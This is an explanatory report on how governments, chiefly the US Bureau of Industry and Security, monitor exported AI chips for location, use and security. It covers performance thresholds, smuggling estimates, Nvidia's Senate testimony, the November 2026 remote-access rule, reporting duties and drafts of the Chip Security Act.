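# Monitoring exported AI chips for location, use and security

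## Why governments want to see exported AI chips after delivery

Monitoring exported AI chips means tracking where advanced processors are after they leave the seller, how heavily their owners use them and for whom, and whether the chips and the buildings that house them are secure. It is part of export control, the body of law governments use to restrict foreign sales of sensitive goods. The United States imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to keep the chips from China, and tightened the controls a year later. American companies design the leading chips, so US law applies to most of the world's supply.

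Export control does most of its work at the moment of sale. An exporter checks the buyer, applies for a licence if the rules call for one, and ships the goods. In the United States the agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. BIS has since added reporting duties, most recently in a rule of November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document gives the official reason for the controls: enough computing power can train and run models that help a state develop weapons of mass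 destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. (BIS now writes "super intelligence" where nearly everyone else writes "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

### How the rules measure a chip

An accelerator is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first designed to draw images on screens. Training a model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and an accelerator does a vast number of those multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer, and analysts often measure computing power in equivalents of its H100 chip.

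US rules grade chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count both already, so TPP is usually the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

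TPP leaves out memory, which often limits real performance. Nvidia's H20, designed to fit under an earlier version of the US limits, has a TPP of only about 2,400 but moves data to and from memory faster than the H100. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States began to require a licence for them in April 2025.

TPP can be added up across chips, so it can also measure the computing performance of a whole data centre. For example, one threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

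### Who handles a chip, and what each can see

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to foundries, companies that make chips to order. Its main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Specialist firms then package and test the chips. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell build them into computers, which reach data centres directly or through distributors. The company that runs a data centre is called the operator, and the customers who rent computing power from it are called tenants.

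| Company | What it normally sees | Where its view ends |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Serial numbers, its own customers, and whatever later owners report or let it inspect | Resales further down the chain |
| Foundry and packager | The design, the quantity and the firm that placed the order | Who stands behind that firm, and who buys the chips |
| Server maker | The purchaser, the delivery address, requests for repairs | Where the server goes after delivery |
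| Distributor | The next buyer's paperwork | Whether that buyer is a real business |
| Operator | The machines, their power draw and network traffic, the tenant's contract | What the tenant computes, and on whose behalf |
| Tenant | Its own software and jobs | Most of the hardware underneath |

Nobody in this chain sees all of it, and those who see part of it can be deceived. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If that is right, TSMC did not know who its customer was. Chip designers can send inspectors, but inspectors depend on what they are shown. Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, told a House committee about a method of deceiving inspectors that journalists at The Information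 had uncovered in December 2024. Smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other machines.

Governments have few inspectors. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, counted one US export control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025.

### Export, diversion and remote access

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, shipping a server from California to a data centre in Malaysia is an export. If the buyer sends the server on to Thailand, that is a re-export. If the buyer instead sells it to another firm in Malaysia, or puts it to a new end use there, that is an in-country transfer. US authority applies to the chips at each of these steps. It also covers chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because American technology goes into them.

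Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. Smuggling into China is the clearest example, but diversion can also happen within a country. A sale within Malaysia to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company, for instance, is diversion if it takes place without the required licence. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. Some smugglers have labelled the boxes as tea or toys.

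Remote access means using a chip's computing power over a network while the chip stays where it is. A developer in Shanghai who rents servers in Johor gets much of what the export ban was meant to withhold, without any shipment for customs to inspect. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity as a service fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Companies used this gap, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of that demand to data centres that rented the computing power to Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for remote access above a certain volume.

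### How many chips have gone astray

Evidence of smuggling comes from indictments, journalists' interviews with sellers and online listings, and analysts' estimates based on it have grown. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) estimated that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried. Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before that month. By mid-2024, The Information had spoken to participants in eight separate smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

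CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. This is the figure that policymakers quote most often, and it is the median of a simulation that modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from server makers or chip designers and sending on part of what they receive. The simulation drew random values many times for uncertain inputs, such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders, and the totals ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. On the same assumptions, smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the computing power that China acquired for training models that year, with a median of 10%.

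CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Their stated stock implied that around 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. That is roughly in line with the simulation, but the analysts call the listings patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers of contraband have reason to exaggerate their stock.

In 2025 demand moved to newer chips. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia chips worth more than $1 billion had reached China between April and July, during the roughly three months when Washington blocked sales of the H20. The most sought-after model was Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100. Grey-market prices can be well above the manufacturer's, so the dollar figure is only a rough guide to the number of chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts it to about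 24,000 chips with the computing power of some 44,000 H100s.

That April 2026 report contains the most thorough estimate so far. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half. Epoch AI also estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their combined computing power tripled because smugglers had switched to faster models.

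Epoch AI's total combines two estimates. The first starts outside China with a database of alleged diversions, discounts it for false or overstated claims, and then scales it up for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second starts inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each is likely to handle in a year, giving a median of about 700,000.

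The agreement between the resale and diversion estimates is only limited evidence that they are right. The resale estimate takes its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS, so it does not independently confirm the CNAS work. The diversion estimate depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI assumes 25%, a figure taken from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10% to 80%. The documented cases total roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about nine tenths of that. One is a US indictment over servers made by Supermicro. The other is Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing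 chips went to China.

A few hundred thousand H100-equivalents is a reasonable working figure, though nobody can currently estimate it to much better than a factor of two in either direction. None of these estimates includes remote access.

### Nvidia's change of position

On a trip to Taiwan in 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." In November of that year he told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" to China, a remark senators later read back to him, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that he had also claimed to know the location of every chip Nvidia produced.

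On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang conceded under oath to the Senate Banking Committee that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). He said Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which build them into machines with other firms' parts and sell the machines to data centres and clouds. He attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

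This describes the trade accurately but fits Megaspeed less well. Epoch AI notes reporting that Megaspeed bought partly from Nvidia itself, and Nvidia's staff had visited its data centres. Some Megaspeed employees did not want them to examine the equipment. In June 2025, five months before the Bloomberg interview, Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia would not sell to. Huang testified that he learned of the ban only "sometime later", and maintains that Nvidia has no proof that Megaspeed smuggled anything. The Justice Department is investigating.

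Whatever investigators conclude about Huang's candour, "no evidence" was a weak assurance, because the company could not see most of the chain and its inspectors had been unable to get inside. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang now concedes that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and calls for industry and government to work together.

### What a regulator would want to know

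Governments' most basic need is to know where a chip is. Physical smuggling is the best-documented violation, but a national estimate of smuggled chips does not help an investigator find a particular server. If BIS knew that a given chip had left Malaysia, it could trace the sale back to the exporter and buyer responsible. CNAS uses this argument to support having owners periodically prove that their chips are not in China, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks.

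A chip's location reveals little about its use, though. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. The Atlantic Council supports location checks but accepts this limit, so it also wants BIS to look at who owns a data centre and how it controls access to its cloud. A regulator would therefore want to know how heavily the chips are used, how many work together on one job, and which customer is running it. Thousands of chips that a newly founded company runs at full capacity for weeks deserve a closer look than the same chips split among hundreds of small customers.

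A regulator would also want to know about a chip's security, including whether its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) is still the version the maker approved, whether anyone has opened or altered the server, and whether the site can keep intruders out. Intruders can steal the models stored on the machines as well as the machines themselves. Security also determines how far a regulator can trust data about a chip's location and activity, because that data may come from the chip itself, and an owner who can rewrite the firmware may be able to falsify it.

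## What exporters must report under current rules

BIS receives very little of this information today. The little it gets comes mostly from the companies that sell the chips, and most of it describes a sale rather than what happened afterwards. This reporting dates from the late 1990s, when U.S. officials were worried about supercomputer exports.

### Reports on high-performance computers

American officials feared at the time that China and other countries would use imported high-performance computers to design weapons, so exporters had to report each sale after shipping. The duty is still in the regulations. Section 743.2 of the EAR, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Special Reporting and Notification*, covers computers above a certain speed that go to a group of destinations known as Computer Tier 3, China among them. It also covers parts that speed up a computer the exporter has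 already delivered. By the last day of the month after the export, the exporter must send BIS:

- its own name, address and telephone number;
- the licence number and the date of export;
- the name, address, telephone number and contact person of the end user;
- the carrier, and the number of the air waybill or bill of lading;
- a description of the goods, with quantities, model numbers, serial numbers and speed;
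- a signed statement that all this is accurate to the best of its knowledge.

For sales to China the exporter adds the number of the Chinese end-user certificate.

An official with this form can go to the address and check whether the serial number on the machine matches the one on the form. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined such visits in the late 1990s and concluded that they could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner used it for. A university can use the same computer to model the weather one week and a missile's flight the next, and a visitor would see no difference.

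The regulations address use through a security safeguard plan. A company that applies for a licence to send a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 destination must attach the plan, signed by the end user. The plan is meant to ensure that the computers are used for peaceful purposes, according to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations. BIS receives the plan before the computer leaves, so the plan is evidence only of what the buyer agreed to.

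### Two schemes that BIS has withdrawn

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began offering to vet data centres instead of each shipment. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a "Data Center VEU" status for operators that met certain prerequisites. Exporters could then send an approved operator nearly everything a data centre needs, apart from certain military goods, without applying for a licence each time. The status extended an older Validated End User programme, under which exporters report once a year on what they have sent and approved end users agree to inspections by American officials.

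The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone much further, requiring a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorting countries into tiers. Using approved data centres would have been one of the main ways to avoid needing a licence. An exception for small orders would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, or roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs by the White House's estimate. According to a summary on JD Supra (2025), a website for law firms' publications, BIS would have closely monitored locations, end users and end uses under the rule, and approved operators would have had baseline security obligations.

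No operator had to meet those obligations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule and delayed several security paragraphs until 15 January 2026. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce any of the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule and the data centre status, although the older Validated End User programme survives. There is therefore no record of whether foreign operators could have met the security standards or how BIS would have checked.

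### A licence for renting out computing power

The November 2026 rule, which took effect on 19 November, mainly concerns a data centre's customers. A new section of the EAR, 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and the arms-embargoed destinations in Country Group D:5, such as China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. BIS decides applications case by case and allows no licence exceptions.

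The threshold is easy to turn into hardware. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is 757.96, so a data centre crosses the line with the 758th chip. That is 95 servers of eight chips each, and the commonly quoted "about 750" is the same sum rounded. Newer chips reach the line sooner, as calculations in The National Law Review show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
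|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Section 744.24 figure is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence. But the Diffusion Rule counted shipments to a customer, while Section 744.24 counts only the computing power that a data centre makes available to restricted companies, however large the site is. An operator with 10,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a firm in Shanghai, because their combined computing power (700 × 15,832, or about 11.1 million) is below the figure.

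TPP is also a measure of speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a tenant has the chips. As the rule is worded, a tenant that has 800 H100s for a week exceeds the threshold and a tenant that has 700 for a year does not, although the second can do about 45 times as much computing.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore from the same operator. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the operator runs the two sites as one pool, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the rule applies.

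Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that BIS has not clearly settled whether operators must add up the access of separate restricted customers at one site. For example, if two unrelated Chinese companies each have access to 500 H100s, that access needs no licence when counted separately (7.9 million TPP each) but does when counted together (15.8 million). Another law firm's guide, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advises operators to track computing power for each customer group across linked sites. That is a sensible minimum, but it would be safer to add up all restricted customers until BIS clarifies the point.

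If a data centre rents chips to a company from an unrestricted country, and that company trains models for a Chinese one, the rule treats the computing power as going to the Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reads the preamble as also covering a company that helps with the training or merely provides models to a restricted company. Taken literally, this could include a Singapore software firm that sells a chatbot to a retailer in Guangzhou, which seems broader than BIS needs for its stated purpose.

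**Later changes of use.** BIS treats a switch to a restricted use as an in-country transfer. For example, if an operator in Frankfurt bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers and rents 1,000 of them to a firm in Shenzhen in 2027, it needs a licence from BIS, although no chip has moved. An operator that acquired the chips second-hand and had no part in the original import would also need one. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that switching to a restricted use needs authorisation.

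**Existing customers.** Data centres that provided a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies before the rule came out have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that the operator must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS has not defined "significant volume". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it probably means more than the 12 million threshold.

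Below that threshold, an older control still applies to operators. Since October 2023 the EAR has required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country, and BIS now reads this to cover chips in a data centre where such an entity is the main remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. A site with 500 H100s that rents 300 to one Chinese company provides it with only 4.7 million TPP, but the company uses 60% of the site, so the control applies. BIS maintains that the control always meant this and wants companies that broke it to report themselves.

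*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Another firm, WilmerHale, questions whether BIS has the statutory power to impose all parts of the rule. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over cloud access, but Congress has not passed the bill. The licence requirement is already in force, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

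### What suppliers must find out about their customers' customers

A licence requirement that depends on what the supplier knows gives the supplier a reason not to ask questions. BIS has tried to remove that reason. A supplier that wants to show it lacked knowledge must get information from the foreign data centre about its know-your-customer checks and be able to produce that information. The checks must establish whether people or companies in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

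A server maker selling to a data centre in Norway would ask how the centre identifies its customers, which ownership records it checks, what it found, and how much computing power it provides to each customer connected to a restricted country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as a duty to obtain and keep records. The server maker does not have to send them to BIS every month or year.

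That limits what the duty can achieve. If BIS already suspects a data centre, the file will show who told whom what, and this is useful evidence against a supplier that ignored warning signs. It will not alert BIS to a data centre that nobody suspects yet. The file also relies on second-hand claims from the data centre, and the front companies in the smuggling cases had paperwork too.

Suppliers must file an online report with BIS to use the exclusion for commercial recommender systems, the software with which shops and social networks choose what to show each user. Under this exclusion, the licence requirement does not apply to computing power that a restricted company uses only for such a system. The report must include the customer, the aggregate TPP provided and the checks the supplier has made. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers only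 tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify.

The recommender report comes closest of all the filings in the November rule to describing how chips are used. It gives BIS a customer's name, a quantity of computing power and a purpose. But the purpose is what the supplier believes after its checks, and the tenant can train a language model on the same chips by loading different software. Companies cannot be sure of the exclusion either. Katten notes that, under a passage in the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which contradicts the rule's text.

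### The monthly report under section 743.10

The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. It applies to all recipients except those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. In exchange, BIS wants a monthly report under a new section 743.10.

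The supplier files the report. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale put the duty on the exporter, as does the body of Katten's guide, although the guide's list of key points says that American recipients "are exempt but must report monthly". Morrison Foerster gives the fullest description, in which the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports. A recipient would therefore report only if it re-exported or transferred the chips itself, for example by moving servers from its site in Malaysia to its site in Thailand.

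The report is due by the first business day of the month after the transaction. According to the National Law Review, it must contain:

- the parties to the transaction;
- the ultimate parent of each party;
- the ultimate destination;
- any additional end users;
- the export classification of the goods, down to the paragraph;
- the product name;
- the SKU, which is the seller's stock code for the product;
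- the TPP;
- the quantity;
- the date of the transaction.

Suppose that a server maker in Texas sells 32 servers to the Malaysian subsidiary of a cloud company in Seattle on 18 December 2026. Each server holds eight H100s. The report is due on Monday 4 January 2027, and with invented companies it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parties | Lone Star Servers, Texas (seller); Puget Cloud Malaysia (buyer) |
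| Ultimate parents | Lone Star Servers, Texas; Puget Cloud, Seattle |
| Ultimate destination | Puget Cloud's data centre in Johor, Malaysia |
| Additional end users | None |
| Classification | 4A090.a |
| Product name | Eight-GPU H100 server |
| SKU | LS-H100-8 |
| TPP | 15,832 per chip; 4,052,992 for the order |
| Quantity | 32 servers |
| Date | 18 December 2026 |

BIS learns from the report that an American-owned data centre in Johor should have 256 more H100s than it had in November. This helps inspectors by giving them an address and a number of chips to expect. The report also covers more transactions than the supercomputer form, which applies only to exports, not to re-exports or transfers within a country.

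The entries describe the servers only as of 18 December. By March the servers might be running at full capacity for a pharmaceutical company, still in their boxes or on their way to Shenzhen, and the form at BIS would be the same. An honest owner that moved them would file a new report or apply for a licence, but a smuggler would not. The form also doesn't cover how heavily the chips are used, who rents them, what firmware they run or how well the building is guarded.

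The report also has no field for serial numbers. An inspector who counts 32 servers in Johor cannot tell from the report whether they are the 32 that Lone Star sold, and an investigator who finds an H100 server in Shenzhen cannot use the reports to trace it to a particular sale. Lone Star presumably has the serial numbers on file, but BIS would have to know which company to ask. BIS could easily have required serial numbers, since it already asks for them for supercomputers, and for certain thermal imaging cameras when an exporter ships more than 100 without an individual licence.

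The monthly reports are also narrow in scope, covering only the buyers in the five countries that BIS trusts most. They leave out sales to a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, because the seller needs a licence and BIS learns of the sale from the application. Section 743.10 does not apply to sales to Japan or Germany.

Foundries that make advanced chips for certain designers must also report to BIS every quarter under section 743.9, added in January 2025. They list each designer, the product names and the number of chips sold, and attach a form recording their checks on the customer. The reports address the use of front companies to order chips, which Huawei allegedly did at TSMC. They cover the chips only up to their sale to the designer, long before anyone installs them in a data centre.

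### China, the Emirates and Malaysia

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) demands the most information about chips that it allows into China. It normally refused licences for chips up to about the level of the H200 until January, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026), an applicant must identify its customers' remote end users in listed countries of concern and certify that the customers have "sufficient" security procedures. It must also certify that American buyers have enough of the product and that a third party in the United States has tested the chips' performance before export.

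This is the closest current US rules come to a security condition for AI chips abroad, but it is weak because the exporter vouches for the customer's procedures only once, in its application. An application that lists remote users does give BIS information that the monthly report lacks.

By contrast, the United States eased its rules for chips going to the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 with "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". The November rule requires a licence for the UAE only where the July rule would, with a presumption that BIS will approve. Holland & Knight describes an exception for transactions in which every party is on a list of preapproved entities. Like the withdrawn data centre status, this approach relies on BIS choosing companies in advance, but it covers only one country.

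The governments of countries that receive the chips also want this information, and may have less of it than BIS. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 for all high-performance American AI chips entering or leaving the country (Wong, *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*). On 1 December 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He has asked Washington for a list of the importers so that officials can keep a registry and monitor whether the equipment leaves the country again, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

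The minister's remark is hard to reconcile with 16 months of compulsory permits. Either many importers never applied, or the permits do not identify the company that ends up with the chips. A list from BIS would help only in part, because its licence applications and monthly reports for Malaysia begin with the November rule. For the chips that arrived during the boom of the preceding years, Washington would have to ask Nvidia and the server makers.

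Malaysia also plans to collect information itself. In November Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. The power figures would be more unusual, because none of the American reports contains a measurement from a working data centre. If a site declares thousands of GPUs but uses hardly any electricity, the GPUs are either idle or gone, and officials could notice this without opening a server. Malaysia has good reason to go ahead, because the Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the US export control system.

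## Proposals to require continuing checks on exported chips

Like Malaysia, some American legislators want information about chips after delivery. The American proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require security measures on exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a companion bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), with seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach a version to the annual defence bill. Legislators had by then rewritten much of the text, and some later versions would give the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) less information than the original.

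### The Senate bill of May 2025

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips with the export classification 3A090 and computers with the classification 4A090, the main codes for advanced AI hardware. It also covers 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which are for equally powerful products that fall mainly under another heading, and any successor or similar codes. The bill has no exception for chips sold for purposes other than AI, so it would include a gaming card fast enough to fall under 3A090.

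The bill defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as any security mechanism that works through software, firmware, hardware or physical means. The requirement is narrower. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce must require covered products to have mechanisms that "implement location verification" before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The techniques must be feasible and appropriate on the date of enactment, so the Secretary could not demand a technique under this clause that had not yet been developed.

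The bill does not say how often a chip's location must be checked or who should receive the results. A chip that proved its location once a year would seem to comply as well as one that did so every hour. The requirement also applies only when a chip is moved or changes hands, so it would not cover chips already in foreign data centres until their owners lawfully moved or resold them. It would never cover the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably taken to China.

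BIS would hear about suspicious chips through a separate duty to notify. Anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export, re-export or transfer the chips would have to report "promptly" to the Under Secretary who heads BIS on obtaining credible information that:

- a chip is somewhere other than the location in the application;
- someone has diverted it to a user other than the one in the application;
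- someone has tampered with it or tried to, for example by disabling or deceiving the location check.

The proposed reporting duty is wider than the monthly report under section 743.10 because it covers events after the sale. But it depends on what the exporter learns, and the exporter would have no obligation to investigate. The location check is meant to fill that gap by producing evidence the exporter can't easily ignore. However, every covered chip sent abroad would need a location mechanism, while only holders of an authorisation would have to report. A company can normally send H100s to a German firm without a licence, so if those chips later turned up in Shenzhen, the company might have no duty under the reporting clause to tell anyone.

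The bill also requires the Commerce and Defense departments to assess within a year whether chips need further mechanisms. They must consider methods to prevent tampering, ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is doing), which is the only part of the bill that concerns what a chip computes. For each method, the departments must determine the cost, the effect on performance, the risk of introducing new vulnerabilities, and how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat it at scale.

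The cost of defeating a method at scale may be the most useful of these figures. If a method costs $1 million to break once, and the same trick then works on every chip, that cost will deter someone with ten chips. But a smuggler with 10,000 chips would pay only $100 per chip, a tiny fraction of an H100's price.

The Secretary must, within two years of completing the study, require any mechanism the study finds appropriate. If each step took the full time allowed, location checks would start after six months and further mechanisms after three years.

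### How the House rewrote it

In July 2025, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) doubled the time allowed for the location requirement to a year. ("ANS" stands for amendment in the nature of a substitute, which replaces the whole text of a bill.) In August, Huizenga prepared a cleaner version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for that year's defence bill. Both drafts kept location verification and the compulsory reports but dropped workload verification from the study.

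The larger changes are in the version Huizenga offered for the next defence bill in June 2026, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026):

| Clause | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| What the mechanism must show | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
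| Products | All chips and computers under the listed codes | Only those designed or marketed for data centres |
| Reports to BIS | Compulsory, on credible information | Optional for Commerce to require, when a check fails |
| Study of workload verification | Yes | No |
| Further mechanisms after the study | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver | None | Yes, after 30 days' notice to Congress |

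The most important change in the House amendment is that it replaces the Senate bill's location check with "reliable verification" of diversion. A mechanism only has to show that the chips have not gone to a destination of concern, which is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary adds. Suppose that a company in Johor has a licence for 256 H100s and sends them to Thailand without permission. The Senate bill's location check would reveal the move, and the exporter would have to report it. Under the House amendment, the chips in Thailand would pass, as would chips that the company sold to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Johor.

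Smuggled chips usually pass through a third country. Checking a chip's exact location could reveal the first suspicious move while investigators still had a chance of recovering the chips, whereas checking only that it is not in China would miss a move to a third country. But it is easier to show that a chip is not in China than to show exactly where it is, and the simpler check produces fewer false alarms when a cloud company moves servers between its own sites. It also gives BIS less information about lawful customers.

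The amendment also offers exporters several ways to comply, a list that first appeared in the July 2025 draft:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity the Secretary considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server;
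- other mechanisms that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary may vary the mechanism by region and by company. An American cloud company in Johor might only have to sign a statement at regular intervals (attestation), while a Malaysian-owned competitor there might have to accept audits or install software. To use attestation, a company must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The 2025 drafts mentioned only control and operation. Without the requirement to control repair and disposal, an operator could plausibly write off working chips as broken and sell them as scrap.

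No version sets a timetable more specific than "periodic." Commerce could choose monthly or annual checks when it writes the rule, and the difference matters because a server can travel from Malaysia to Shenzhen in days.

The Senate bill requires exporters to report problems to BIS, while the June amendment says only that the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, so Commerce could leave it out. If Commerce included it, however, the requirement could cover more cases. The Senate bill requires a report when an exporter has credible information that something is wrong, which might not include a chip that simply stops responding. The amendment lets Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray, after a reasonable time for repairs, so a lack of response would be enough. This broader trigger is an improvement because smugglers are more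 likely to disconnect a tracking system than to let it reveal that a chip is in Shenzhen.

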